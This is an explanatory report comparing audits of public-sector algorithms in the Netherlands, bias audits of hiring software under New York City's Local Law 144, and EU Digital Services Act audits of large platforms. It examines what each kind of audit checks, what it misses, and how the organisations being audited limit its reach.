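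The framework lists risks under each theme and pairs each one with a question for the auditor. Some questions can only be answered from records, such as whether the organisation has assessed the effects on privacy. Others concern the algorithm itself, such as whether its data contain unwanted bias. An auditor can answer that question by testing the data, or by asking whether the organisation has tested them. An organisation can sometimes satisfy the question without avoiding the risk. For example, one listed risk is that the algorithm's predictions are poor, but the matching question is whether the organisation uses performance indicators.

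*Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the Algemene Rekenkamer's full Dutch report on the nine algorithms, explains how the auditors used the framework. They asked each organisation to explain how it limited each risk and to supply documents as proof. They then assessed the answers, sent their assessment back for comment and revised it in light of any new documents. At least two auditors assessed each algorithm before the whole team discussed it. The auditors rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high, and an algorithm failed if any important risk was still high.

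### Three passes and six failures

The auditors picked algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and that they thought were most likely to be misused. The six failures therefore don't mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

The three algorithms that passed were technically simple. One matches a number plate to an address so that a traffic fine reaches the right person. Another gives municipalities information for checking welfare payments, and the third helps decide whether someone is medically fit to drive.

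Three others, used for housing benefit, state pensions and COVID-19 business support, failed mainly on IT management. The organisations could not show that only staff who needed access could see the data or change the algorithm. Checking the controls was the right method here, because an algorithm can work correctly until someone tampers with it, so testing its decisions would probably not have revealed this weakness.

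The last three failed on several points. The police used past crime data to forecast where and when incidents were likely, but did not check the forecasts for bias. If officers had patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily, they would have recorded more crime there, and the forecasts could lead to more patrols in the same places. The migration department had outsourced a search tool without adequate agreements on who was responsible for what.

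The National Office for Identity Data had the same problem with software that judged the quality of passport photos. The office didn't know which features of a photo the software used and couldn't check whether it still worked as intended. The auditors warned that the software might reject photos of people from some nationalities more often than others. Running a few thousand varied photos through the software and comparing rejection rates by nationality could test this, but the auditors' method did not include such a test.

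Most of the nine organisations had not checked for bias, so the auditors concluded that they could not rule it out. The finding was accurate, but citizens could not learn from it whether an algorithm had treated anyone unfairly.

The scope also left out a notorious model that the tax authority's benefits department had used to pick applications for manual checks. The Dutch data protection authority had found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. The auditors first selected the model but dropped it because the department had stopped using it in 2020, and they examined only algorithms still in use.

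### The COVID-19 support model

The auditors looked most closely at the Netherlands Enterprise Agency's risk model for businesses that had lost revenue in the pandemic. When a business applied for help with its fixed costs, the model compared the application with other government data, such as tax returns. If the model rated the application low-risk, the agency paid within five days without an official's review. If the amount was large or there were signs of misuse, an official reviewed the application and decided.

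The auditors interviewed staff at the agency and the economics ministry and analysed documents about the process. They also saw the models used in the audit. None of their findings came from running the model on test cases or from deciding old applications again. The last column below gives examples of tests that could have added to their findings.

| Subject | What the auditors found | A possible test |
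|---|---|---|
| Human review | The model never rejected an application by itself | Check in a sample of files how often officials departed from the model's advice |
| Input data | The model did not use nationality or similar variables | Compare how often different groups of applicants had to wait for a manual check |
| Access | The agency could not show that only the necessary staff had access | Try to log in with the accounts of people who had left |
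| Accuracy | The agency had not analysed the differences between applications and awards | Have experienced officials decide a sample of applications again |

The finding on accuracy matters most to taxpayers and applicants. The auditors noted that without this analysis, nobody could say whether the agency was right to approve or reject the applications. They left it to the agency to produce the missing evidence about results.

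### What the government did

The Court of Audit sent its report to parliament but had no power to stop an algorithm. The state secretary for digitisation asked the ministries' own information and privacy officers whether the six algorithms could responsibly stay in use while the organisations fixed the problems, and she was satisfied with their replies.

Several of the organisations rejected some or all of the auditors' conclusions. The auditors called the responses from the police and the migration department worrying and suggested that the responsible minister step in. They promised to follow up on all their recommendations.

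Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed AI across central government. Its *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that 70 organisations were using or had used 433 AI systems, of which 167 were still experimental. The organisations had not weighed the benefits against the risks for more than half the systems, and they had published only 5 percent in the public register of algorithms. All 70 replied, according to the Dutch version, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, but they described their own systems, so the survey could have missed any they overlooked or did not regard as AI.

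The auditors also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, because the EU's AI Act imposes heavier duties on high-risk systems. Officials in Chile had a similar incentive and avoided the purchasing method with the most checks. The auditors' finding doesn't prove that any organisation has acted on the incentive, though.

### A police system in 2026

In May 2026 the Algemene Rekenkamer reported on iTrechter, a system the Dutch police use to analyse data from sensors such as number-plate cameras. The police write profiles of suspicious behaviour, and a vehicle that fits one produces a "hit". Officers then decide whether to follow it up. The office's yearly audit of the justice ministry, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, applied the 2021 framework to one motorway team's use of the system. The auditors checked 48 risks and concluded that the police controlled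 most of them well or partly.

Some of these controls were substantial. A public prosecutor had to approve each profile before use, no profile could run for more than a year, and officers often discussed profiles with the people who built them. But the police had not done the privacy assessment that the law required. The software was also outdated, and the police had been planning to replace it for five years.

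The auditors looked for results but found that the police did not track what hits from this team's profiles led to. Nobody could tell how many hits officers followed up, or how many of those were useful. The audit found that the police control most of the risks, but it contains no evidence on whether iTrechter helps to catch criminals. Following a sample of new hits from the camera to the roadside would have provided some evidence.

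The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) answers questions from members of parliament about bias and privacy. The police justified the characteristics in their profiles with objective information, which reduced the risk of direct discrimination. But they had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which can occur when a neutral-looking profile picks out one group more than others. For about half the profiles examined, they had not explicitly explained why they needed the personal data. The audit office examined only how the police controlled iTrechter's risks and did not check whether the cameras' operation complied with privacy law.

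### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam's welfare model shows what testing can add, because journalists tested it after the city's auditors had examined it. From 2017 the city used the model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to re-examine. In 2021 the city's own audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, said in the summary of its report *Gekleurde technologie* that the city had no complete list of its algorithms and did not evaluate whether they worked better than older methods. It also warned that the welfare model could produce biased results, partly because it used low literacy as a proxy for another characteristic.

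The summary describes a risk of bias but gives no measured difference between groups. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, later obtained the model and tested all 315 of its inputs. To test gender, for example, the journalists made two copies of the city's training data. They listed everyone as a man in one copy and as a woman in the other, left everything else unchanged, and compared the scores. They found that the model gave higher risk scores to women, parents, young people and people who spoke poor Dutch, among others.

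This experiment could show that a characteristic raised someone's score, but not whether the higher score was justified. The journalists had no data on whether women, for instance, broke the rules more often. The training data also didn't represent all the city's welfare recipients.

Some of their most damaging evidence came from the city's files. An internal evaluation found that the model was only 50 percent more accurate than choosing people at random. The city's programmers had also written a script to check whether the model flagged too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that it had not used the script, but it could still have truthfully answered yes to an auditor who asked only whether a bias check existed.

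The audit office had stronger rights to information than the journalists. According to Rekenkamer Rotterdam's research manual, the *Onderzoekshandboek*, the city's auditors are entitled to all the documents and records they consider necessary. The journalists spent almost two years getting what they needed, and the city refused to give them the training data, then accidentally disclosed it in the code behind some charts. Lack of legal access therefore doesn't explain why the journalists did the more thorough test.

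The audit may still have had more effect. The city accepted all six recommendations and suspended the model in mid-2021, a few months after the report and well before the journalists had the model. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it suspended the model because internal assessments had found bias it could not remove. The audit probably added pressure, but its influence is hard to separate from that of the city's own tests.

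Much of the city's response concerned procedures. Gemeente Rotterdam (2021), the city government, planned to hire an algorithm expert, create an advisory board and standardise impact assessments. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the national government said the audit had shown that Rotterdam needed to keep better records of how it checked variables for discrimination. Better records would give the next auditor more to examine, but they would not make the model less biased.

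The city also began developing a replacement but had paused the work by the summer of 2023, according to its letter *'Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers'* (2023). In the same letter, the city argued that a re-examination was a routine meeting about someone's benefit, not a fraud investigation. The audit office examined the city's algorithms again at the city council's request. The trade publication Gemeente.nu described the second report as much milder than the first.

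### GAO's framework

GAO published its own AI accountability framework in 2021 for federal agencies and the auditors who examine them. It has four parts, each with questions and suggested audit procedures. Governance covers an organisation's goals, responsibilities and risk management, and data covers the quality and origin of the information a system uses. Performance covers whether the system's results fit its purpose, and monitoring covers whether it stays reliable over time.

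GAO's framework has a separate part on performance, which makes results harder to overlook than in the Dutch framework, where they are one of many subjects under the model and its data. But an auditor can still examine performance just by reading an agency's own test reports. An auditor applying GAO's framework to iTrechter would face the same missing records as the Dutch auditors and would have to decide whether to report the gap or collect the data herself.

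### What public auditors have and lack

Public auditors have a legal right to information, choose what to examine, and publish what they find. Private AI auditors usually lack these advantages. For example, the Dutch interior ministry had to ask the Court of Audit which algorithms it would examine in 2025 when a member of parliament wanted to know. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), the ministry's reply to parliament, says that the court would examine three, as in earlier years, but could not yet say which.

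At three a year, the office would need 40 years to examine each of the 120 AI systems that the 2024 survey counted in regular use, and most would have changed or disappeared by then. Local audit offices do even less. The Dutch data protection authority's *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* says that those who oversee local government's AI, including audit offices, are short of capacity and expertise, and that only a few local audit offices occasionally examine AI. When Utrecht's audit office did, its main conclusion was that city staff did not always follow the rules for algorithms, so it was not always clear whether they had done enough to reduce the risks (Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'* (2025)).

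A shortage of specialists would help explain why auditors rely on documents. They can use the same questions for a pension calculator and a crime forecast, while each test needs its own design and data. Large tests are possible when an agency cooperates. Holstege (2025) and six colleagues worked with the Dutch education agency to check for bias in an algorithm that had given students risk scores from 2012 to 2023, covering more than 250,000 students. Privacy law can prevent auditors from obtaining data on characteristics such as ethnicity, so the team used a tool that looks for bias without such data.

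Public auditors also have limited ability to examine private companies. The Court of Audit could criticise the identity office for not understanding its passport software, but did not learn which variables the supplier had used. A national audit office audits public spending, so it could examine a public hospital's use of the medical chatbot more easily than it could examine the company that built it. Public auditors can also audit the government agencies that are supposed to enforce rules on private companies, as the New York State Comptroller did with New York City's law on hiring software.

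## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain hiring software to commission an independent audit every year and publish the results. The auditors must calculate how often the software selects people of each sex and race, so they measure results, while the Dutch auditors mostly examined controls. But few employers have published an audit, and it is hard to tell from the published ones whether the software is fair.

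### Which employers need an audit

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores CVs or ranks applicants by their answers to a test. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement, meaning that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

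Suppose two banks buy the same software for scoring CVs. One interviews whoever gets the highest scores. The other gives the score 40 percent of the weight and a recruiter's opinion 60 percent. Only the first bank needs an audit, although a biased score could keep the same applicants from getting an interview at either bank.

The duty to have the software audited falls on the employer or employment agency that uses it, not on the vendor that built it. The employer can choose and pay the auditor. The auditor must not have helped use, develop or distribute the software. During the audit, it also can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The rules don't explicitly stop an auditor from selling the employer other services.

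The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the source of the data and the number of applicants and results for each group. It must also tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. An employer that ignores these duties risks a fine of $500 to $1,500 a day.

### Selection rates and impact ratios

A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the tool selects. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. A simple audit might produce these figures:

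| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 150 |
| Selected | 80 | 45 |
| Selection rate | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The women's ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75, so a woman was three-quarters as likely as a man to get through. Auditors make the same calculation for each racial or ethnic group and for combinations such as Black women.

Under a federal guideline called the four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a hiring method disadvantages one group, intentionally or not. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, calls this a rule of thumb. In the example, selecting three more women would have brought the ratio to exactly 0.8.

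Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. One of the department's sample audits, of an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure, keep using the tool and comply with Local Law 144. Other discrimination laws would still apply, so the figure might help a rejected applicant sue.

A low ratio doesn't prove bias either, especially in a small group. In another of the department's examples, a tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This avoids some meaningless ratios, but people in the smallest groups may never learn how a tool treats them.

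### What the ratio leaves out

A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1.0 in a large enough sample. The required calculation wouldn't show that the tool was useless for finding good employees, because it doesn't compare the tool's scores with how people later perform on the job. The law also doesn't require auditors to check how a tool treats disabled, older or pregnant applicants.

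Many tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that employers set their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

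The rules also allow auditors to combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on a combined audit if it contributed some of its own data or has never used the tool. Readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

Testing the tool directly would answer some of these questions. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should at least be able to run their own test cases through an AI system and see the outputs. They could then submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age or in a career gap due to illness, much as journalists changed the gender in Rotterdam's welfare data. Local Law 144 doesn't give auditors the right to do this.

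### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits in the autumn of 2023, as a determined job seeker might. The students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After verifying the findings and asking employers for corrections, the researchers had audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

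These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer may have posted no audit because it used no such software, because it decided its software fell outside the definition, or because it was ignoring the law. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Their sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the city's other workplaces.

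Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. This may reflect which employers chose to publish. Several auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though the researchers don't know why. An employer's lawyers might reasonably prefer risking a city fine, which the researchers put at no more than $547,500 a year, to publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit.

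Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group, later gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. That share can't be compared directly with the earlier nine in 386, because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios and is counted if even one is low. The later collection was also larger and included reports posted by vendors.

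### The quality of the data

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors have to leave them out of the calculation. In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants hadn't given their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 200 and their impact ratio 0.56. If the tool had selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.19.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the rest, the share fell to 28 percent. Neither figure is an estimate of how many tools were biased, but a published ratio of 0.9 is much less reassuring when the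 auditor doesn't know the sex or race of most applicants.

When there is too little real data, the rules allow auditors to use test data. About one report in six did so. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit did not test the hiring tool.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts about how such audits came about. Vendors held much of the data, but the law placed no duties on them, and some were reluctant to share it. One client that had no information on applicants' gender assumed a 50/50 split because that was roughly the national figure. The rules gave so little guidance on choosing data that one auditor said a dishonest colleague could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

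The interviewees also disagreed about what independence required. Some sold clients advice as well as audits, and two said this work paid better than the audit alone. Others thought an auditor should only assess the tool. Some employers had another department of their own company do the audit, which the city's definition of an independent auditor rules out.

These accounts come from people who agreed to talk, and some firms that had published audits declined. Some of the researchers had also taken part in the public consultation on the rules, and the study shares two authors with *Null Compliance*. But several of the auditors were criticising a law that brought them business, which makes their criticism more credible.

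### The State Comptroller's check

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's department had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

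Better access probably doesn't explain the difference, since the audits were public. The Comptroller blamed the department for not using its own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office. The Comptroller's staff checked another inspector's work, as the engineering colleges did when they repeated pollution readings in Gujarat. But the staff compared published audits with the rules, so their findings don't show whether any of the hiring tools were biased.

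The Comptroller's auditors also tested how the city handled complaints by calling 311, the city's helpline, about hiring software. Seventy-five percent of their calls never reached the department. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective".

The department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations would let inspectors see the software run instead of only reading audits, though an employer could choose cases the tool handles well.

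The city has shown more interest in enforcement in 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, warned of more aggressive enforcement by the department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. The warning was about the department's work in general. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) listed three recent developments in the regulation of AI at work. Its entry for New York City was the Comptroller's audit, not a penalty against an employer.

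The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires the city to study how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees. The study could cover questions that the bias audits leave out, but it won't add those questions to the audits.

### Discretion, enforcement and a narrow criterion

The main reason so few audits are public is probably that employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An employer can avoid the audit by giving the software's score slightly less weight, much as Chilean officials avoided auctions. Wright and colleagues suggest that the law cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. They also want employers to file their audits in one public collection, which would make missing ones easier to spot.

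The city's reliance on complaints made it even easier for employers to publish nothing. A rejected applicant rarely knows that software scored her, let alone that the employer should have posted an audit. By September 2024 the city had received no complaints about the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The lack of complaints was almost no evidence of whether employers were complying. But the department also missed problems in audits it had already collected, so more complaints alone would not have fixed its enforcement.

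The published audits reveal so little about fairness mainly because of the criterion they use, not because of either of these. If better enforcement led every covered employer to publish a correct audit, the city would have many more impact ratios, but it still wouldn't know whether the tools chose capable people or treated disabled applicants fairly.

### Is one number better than none?

One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the law was like a first pancake, which always comes out badly but makes the later ones possible. This defence has some merit, because employers rarely publish figures on how their hiring methods treat different groups, and the law has forced some of them to collect the data and discuss it. One auditor described clients who insisted that there must be a mistake in the data before they accepted that their tool had a problem. Wright and colleagues, despite their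 criticisms, think the law may do the most good by making employers consider whether they need such tools at all.

The published figures also let outsiders find the missing data and the random scores. The Dutch audits of government algorithms gave citizens no comparable measurements to question.

An audit's figures can mislead people who don't know how the auditor produced them. When the law took effect, some news reports said companies would have to prove that their software wasn't sexist or racist. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. A figure based on an employer's own applicants is better than none if the audit clearly states what data is missing, but one based on invented scores may be worse than none, because it gives applicants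 a reason to trust a tool that nobody has tested.

### Narrow from the start

New York's law required a calculation and its publication, and most auditors supplied roughly that. The department settled the calculation and the list of covered tools before enforcement began. This differs from the pattern Power's theory would predict, in which auditors begin by examining hiring decisions and gradually settle for examining records.

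Lobbying helped keep the law's reach narrow. Groves and colleagues analysed 46 public comments on the draft rules and found that vendors wanted narrower definitions, while civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" condition. The department kept the condition but strengthened other parts of the rules, such as by widening its definition of machine learning and requiring auditors to report how many applicants they had left out.

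The yearly repeat audits show some early signs of ritualism. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but only 13 with a 2024 successor. Some employers may have stopped using the tools, and the researchers may have missed some reports. A few of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's. An employer that reuses old data can meet the yearly deadline without learning how its software has treated applicants since.

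## Audits of large online platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, gives auditors a much broader job than New York's hiring law. Auditors of Facebook or TikTok must decide whether the company has complied with dozens of duties, from telling users promptly what happened to their complaints to limiting the harm its algorithms do to children. They have found many breaches of the more precise duties. For the broadest duties, they have mostly checked that the company had a documented process, and where the European Commission was already investigating, they have often reached no conclusion.

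The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the law against platforms and search engines that at least a tenth of the EU's population uses each month. The Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as one of these search engines.

Every year these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children's wellbeing, and take steps to reduce them. The assessment must cover recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts or videos each user sees.

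### The rules for auditors

Article 37 of the DSA requires each company to be audited at least once a year by an auditor it hires and pays. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the matters being audited in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules remove some conflicts of interest, but a company can still replace its auditor after one bad report, as plants could under Gujarat's old system.

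The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. The audit must cover all the company's duties under the main chapter of the DSA, so the company can't narrow the scope. Unlike auditors in New York, the auditor has a right to all the data she needs, including personal data, and to access the company's staff, premises, IT systems and testing environments.

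The auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each duty. The company then has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. A negative conclusion brings no automatic penalty.

The regulation is weaker on criteria and testing. It requires auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks the company uses to monitor its own compliance. An auditor who has reservations about a benchmark still gives a conclusion of "positive with comments" if the company has met it. Auditors must always test the company's internal controls, but they have to test an algorithm only if they have reasonable doubts about compliance or think a test is necessary.

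### Protecting children at Pornhub

The third round of audit reports began to appear in late 2026. One concerns Pornhub's duty to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect minors.

The law does not define those words, but the Commission published non-binding guidelines on them in July 2025. The guidelines advise that asking users to declare their own age is not enough, and that sites with high-risk content need to verify it. So on this duty the auditor had a fairly specific criterion that the company had not written.

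In its latest risk assessment, Pornhub refused to introduce age verification across the site, arguing that users would move to less safe sites and that adults would lose privacy. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and rated the site non-compliant for the second year in a row.

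Pornhub openly declined to verify ages, so FTI only had to judge whether the company's reasons were good enough, which didn't require testing an algorithm. FTI was willing to tell a paying client that they weren't. But the first negative conclusion did not change Pornhub's policy, and a second may not either unless the Commission acts on it.

### What auditors did with the algorithms

Recommender systems are harder to judge, because nobody can tell by visiting YouTube what its algorithm shows to other people. In the first round, published at the end of 2024, the accounting firm EY (formerly Ernst & Young) audited YouTube. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that EY inspected the recommender system's documentation and code and confirmed that the main parameters matched those YouTube had publicly disclosed. EY also inspected how YouTube had scored the likelihood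 and severity of each risk.

EY compared YouTube's public description with the code, which went further than reading a policy. But the comparison could not show whether the algorithm led a lonely 14-year-old towards videos about self-harm. EY stated that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms, partly because algorithms may not work as intended. Holznagel replies that this is a reason to test them. KPMG and Deloitte, two other large accounting firms, included similar disclaimers in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn.

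An auditor could set up accounts that behave like those of teenagers and record what the algorithm recommends over several weeks. The Delegated Regulation suggests such tests, including simulated environments, automated data collection from the live service and attempts to make a system fail. Holznagel argues that research and news coverage about recommender systems already give auditors the "reasonable doubts" that make testing mandatory.

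He also gives an example of what they can miss without it. The DSA requires large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook's version was "non-sticky", meaning that the user's choice did not last. EY did not mention the problem. It audited against the text of the law and had not worked out whether a feed that keeps switching off counts as an option.

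ChatGPT's first audit report is due around the end of 2027. Under the Delegated Regulation, a newly listed service's first audit period starts four months after the Commission notifies it, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that start. For services built on large language models, the regulation advises auditors to assess the company's controls first and choose tests based on how strong those controls are.

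### The pattern of opinions

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the results of 23 second-round audits published in late 2025. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in how the audit system is perceived, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

Nineteen of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion. A single negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one duty gets the same result as one that fails twenty. Stripchat, a pornography site, got a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat got a positive one with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open.

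The conclusions on individual duties were much more favourable. Auditors reached a positive conclusion in 79 percent of cases, up from 72 percent the year before, and a negative one in 6 percent, down from 11 percent. Together with the "positive with comments" group, these shares add up to 100 percent, so they evidently exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. The improvement could mean that platforms complied better, but the second round also included four new services, and X had a new auditor.

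The results varied widely between duties.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what the platform decided about content they reported, and how to challenge it | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks (figures rounded) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
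| Explain the main parameters of recommender systems | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |

Auditors found the most failures in the duty to reply to people who report posts, which they could check case by case. A platform records when someone reports a post and when it replies, so auditors can count the late replies. They have no similar count for systemic risks, where their most common conclusion was "positive with comments". In those comments, they mainly asked for better documentation. Platforms may be worse at notifying people than at assessing risks, but the difference could also arise because auditors hesitate to fail a client on a duty they can't measure.

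The two duties on recommender systems in the table are to explain the algorithm and to offer an alternative to it. A platform could do both and still have a feed that harms children, so the absence of negative conclusions does not show that the feeds are safe. Harm to children from a feed comes under systemic risks.

### X and its two auditors

In the first round, EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits. X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI, which was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk.

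*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) sets out FTI's reasons. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X told FTI that a separate assessment of data-related risks existed but did not provide it. X also has a policy of leaving more borderline posts up while limiting how many people see them. X had treated it only as a way to reduce harm, and FTI expected X to consider whether leaving the posts up might also cause harm.

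Most of these criticisms were about missing analysis, so even FTI, the toughest auditor of the first round, was largely checking X's process. But FTI checked what the analysis covered as well as whether X had written one.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It said the law was unclear and that the Commission, which was investigating the same duties, might reach a different view. For the second round, X hired another firm, BDO, which withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. KPMG counts no negative conclusions on the remaining duties in BDO's *Independent Service Auditor’s Report* (2025).

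Of the 19 companies whose services were audited in both rounds, only X and the Chinese marketplace AliExpress changed auditors. Changing auditors is legal, and some audit rules require it to protect independence. X's motive is uncertain, but its new auditor, BDO, belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry body that had already advised auditors to withhold conclusions in such cases, so X could predict that BDO would do so.

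### Where the Commission was already investigating

On 5 December 2025, shortly after X published BDO's report, the Commission fined X €120 million. It found that X's paid "blue checkmark" misled users about which accounts were verified, that X's public library of advertisements lacked essential information, and that X obstructed researchers' access to public data. BDO had given no conclusion on these duties because the Commission had been investigating them since 2023, so the fine did not contradict the audit.

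The same thing happened with Facebook and TikTok. In the first round of audits, EY skipped 14 of Facebook's duties, including several on handling reports of illegal content and users' complaints. Meta, Facebook's owner, has promised changes in both areas, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. In the same round, KPMG gave no conclusion on whether TikTok protected minors. In July 2026 the Commission accused TikTok of failing to protect them, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026).

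Auditors justify their silence on duties under investigation by saying that the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that they also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. But EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully and placed no limits on the audit. EY could have reported what it found and warned that the Commission might know more, much as FTI did in its audit of X. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip a duty because the Commission is investigating it.

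Even when an auditor and the European Commission both reach a conclusion, they can differ without either being wrong. The DSA requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" manner, which Facebook defines as within 72 hours. Suppose an auditor will tolerate up to 5 percent of decisions being late, samples 200 complaints, and finds that Facebook decided 196 of them within 72 hours. Only 2 percent were late, so her conclusion is positive. The Commission could look at the same complaints, decide that the law requires an answer within 24 hours, and find a breach even though the auditor's count was correct.

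The auditor and the Commission may also examine different periods, since an audit covers about a year and an investigation can cover several. The Commission may have complaints or internal documents that the auditor never saw. But these differences can't explain every conflict between their findings. If an auditor reported that an advertising library was complete and the Commission found large gaps in it for the same dates, one of them would have made a mistake.

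### Who should define vague duties

The 72-hour rule is part of a larger dispute about who should decide what the law requires. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. EY audited Meta against the text of the DSA, supplemented by any definitions Meta had supplied. Holznagel found no instance in the Facebook report of EY calling one of those definitions inadequate.

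The auditors' position has some merit. They must give reasonable assurance, which is difficult if nobody has defined "systemic risk" precisely enough for different auditors to identify the same risks. If each auditor interpreted the law independently, similar platforms could receive opposite conclusions, and a platform could look for the auditor with the most convenient interpretation. Reports are already hard to compare. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* examines how the auditors of eight platforms handled one duty, the labelling of influencers' paid posts, and finds significant variation.

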